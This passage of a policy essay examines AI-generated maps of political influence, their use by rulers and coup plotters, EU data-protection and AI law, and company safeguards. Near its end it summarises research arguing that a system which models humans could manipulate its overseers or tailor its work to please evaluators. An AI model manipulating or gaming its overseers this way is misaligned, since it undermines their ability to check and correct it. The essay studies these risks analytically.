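Influence maps would help newcomers, foreign governments and outsiders more than a long-serving ruler, who already knows many of the people who matter. Historians already knew several of the highest-scoring families in the Haitian study for dominating imports and backing coups, and Indian villagers could name their best gossips without a map. But a map could still help a long-serving ruler, because insiders know their own part of the state well and the rest badly. A president may know forty people who matter in the capital and have no idea who really runs a provincial police force. Rulers also learn about the elite from its members, who have reasons to mislead them that a program does not have.

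A more serious difficulty is that public text leaves out the ties that matter most. Secret patrons avoid leaving records, and fear distorts the records that exist. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression removes useful information from the data that AI learns from, so the governments that most want to predict dissent have the worst data for it. But information can come from elsewhere. Yang and a co-author note in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can also improve AI that authoritarian governments use for repression. A state can also collect phone records, bank transfers and locations, which are harder to fake than a newspaper article. The objection is therefore strong against a map made from news but much weaker against one made by a security service, as the household records in GoLaxy's database suggest.

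Mistakes limit even a well-informed state. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that every system for predicting disloyalty must set a threshold for flagging people. If the threshold is low, the state punishes many innocent people and makes enemies of them. If it is high, the state misses real opponents. As in the search for hidden controllers, most of the people flagged will be innocent if real opponents are rare. People also learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. They conclude that more computing power can't remove the problem.

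This argument holds for whole populations, but it is much weaker when a ruler is watching a few hundred generals, ministers and bankers. Plotters may be common in such a group, as they were among Haiti's importers, so a larger share of the suspects will be guilty. A ruler may also accept many false alarms, since dismissing a loyal general is less dangerous to him than missing a coup. He can't do this indefinitely, because each purge gives the survivors a reason to move against him before they are purged too.

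A state can also use lists of people without predicting anything. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The officials already knew whom they wanted to stop, and the health codes were a way to do it. The episode also angered the public, and Anastasopoulos and Lian count that anger among the causes of the protests that followed.

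Another objection is that maps can expose hidden power and so restrain it. Journalists have used them this way, and *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists greater transparency among the ways AI might keep power distributed. A secret coalition is weaker once everyone knows about it, and a map could help scattered opponents find each other. But exposure restrains people only where courts, voters or a free press can act on it. In a country without them, publishing a map of the opposition helps the security service identify its members.

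Access to these maps is important, though equal access would not benefit everyone equally. A president with a map of the army can promote or dismiss the officers on it, while a student with the same map can't. The president can also add secret records to the public ones. Publishing maps of officials, companies and donors while protecting those of private citizens and activists would help to correct the imbalance. 80,000 Hours also notes that most powerful people would lose if a rival took everything, so they have reasons to watch each other. That is probably the best reason to expect resistance, provided they notice in time.

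### What European law forbids

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law most directly relevant to such maps. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal someone's political opinions, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has clearly made public, and important public interests set out in law. Member states also provide exemptions for journalism and research. Mapping the declared party loyalties of members of parliament is therefore usually lawful, but a company that inferred which civil servants secretly favoured the opposition would probably not qualify for an exception.

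The EU's strict rules for sensitive data also cover inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people to declare their interests online. It held that publishing a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation, so the strict rules applied. This is good for privacy, but the same rules can also restrict maps that people build to expose conflicts of interest.

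The EU may soon loosen these rules. On 21 October 2026 member states agreed their position on changes to the GDPR, which the Council of the EU presented as a simplification in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, one change would let companies process sensitive data when developing and operating AI systems, and the Council added safeguards to the Commission's version. Sensitive data includes political opinions, so a broad exception could matter a lot for such maps.

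Critics object more strongly to another provision, Article 88bis. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the privacy group noyb thinks it would make the use of personal data for AI generally lawful without consent. The Council says it keeps the current definition of personal data and clarifies when a person is identifiable, but noyb says the law would often no longer cover user numbers and other pseudonyms. A map of named politicians would remain personal data on either reading. These changes are not yet law, because the European Parliament must still agree its own position and negotiate with the Council.

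Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour substantially, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty. The bans have applied since February 2025. The EU has since revised its AI rules, and adopted the revision on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

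Article 5 concerns a system's effect on a person's decision. Mapping who influences a minister is not manipulation, and neither is using the map to decide whom to meet. A threat might not count as deception if the minister is fully informed about the consequences, though criminal law would cover it. Both laws exclude national security, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. The two laws therefore restrain companies, parties and consultants far more than the security services and armed forces that appear in most coup scenarios.

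### Rules inside AI companies

AI companies can refuse to serve people who misuse their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid covert influence operations in their usage policies. These rules are easier to apply to a thousand fake posts than to a request for a map, because a request to list a minister's allies looks the same whether it comes from a reporter, a lobbyist or a plotter. Forethought notes that some work towards a coup is hard to distinguish from legal activities such as lobbying, and that a suspicious pattern may appear only over many sessions. It therefore recommends that companies keep logs and review them together with information about the user's job. This would catch more misuse, but it would also give the company a detailed and valuable map of what politicians and journalists were investigating.

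AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable, have treated manipulation inconsistently. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to other rules, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, tests whether models can change people's opinions in conversation and whether a model playing an influencer can sway another playing a voter.

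All of this measures how well a model persuades whoever it is talking to. It doesn't measure whether the model can work out whom to talk to, which could matter more when one official's decision is enough. Developers could test this by giving a model documents from an invented organisation and asking who could block a decision. The model couldn't answer from memory, and no real person would be put at risk. The results would show what a model could do with a good set of files, but not how well it would do with the incomplete files most users have.

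Company rules also fail when the threat comes from the company, because a chief executive who can order staff to remove a safeguard is not bound by it. Forethought's remedies include outside audits, security that holds even against senior executives, and sharing strategic capabilities with the legislature, oversight bodies and, where it is safe, the public. It also proposes a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. Sharing is the most promising of these remedies for maps, since a parliament with equally good analysis could notice that the president was replacing every officer who connected two parts of the army. But a determined leader could repeal most such rules, and sharing a powerful system widely makes other misuse easier. The rules also do not constrain anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer.

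### Building systems that know less about people

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more radical safeguard. They asked AI safety researchers to put more work into systems that do not model humans at all, meaning they don't learn how people think, what they want or what they will approve of. They argue that a system with an accurate model of people would need little change to manipulate them, because it can predict which mistakes its overseers will make and what they will overlook.

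Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that an AI system's work is harder to check if the system has learned about people. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network and the design looks good to the engineers. Their approval is fair evidence that the design is good if the system knows nothing about people, but if it has learned what engineers approve of, it may have produced a design that suits their judgement better than it suits the city. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

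Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge the drawbacks of building a system that knows nothing about what humans care about. People want help with tasks that involve people, and even explaining a task to such a system is hard. It might also perform worse than its competitors. Information about people gets in anyway, because a transport network serves passengers and even a puzzle contains some information about its designer. Human oversight adds more, since a system that learns from people's corrections also learns about those people.

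The proposal looks much harder to carry out now than it did in 2019, because developers train the leading models on an enormous amount of human writing. They could instead remove only texts about particular officials, but a model may still be able to infer the missing information from what remains, as GPT-3.5 did when it identified hidden cities from scattered distances. The proposal is more practical for specialised systems, such as models that design proteins or check proofs, because they don't need political biographies in their training data.

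It would also protect against only some of the dangers. A system that knew nothing about people would be much less able to manipulate its overseers, whatever its goals. But a ruler who wanted a map of the army would use a different program, and older programs that count names and match careers need no general understanding of people.
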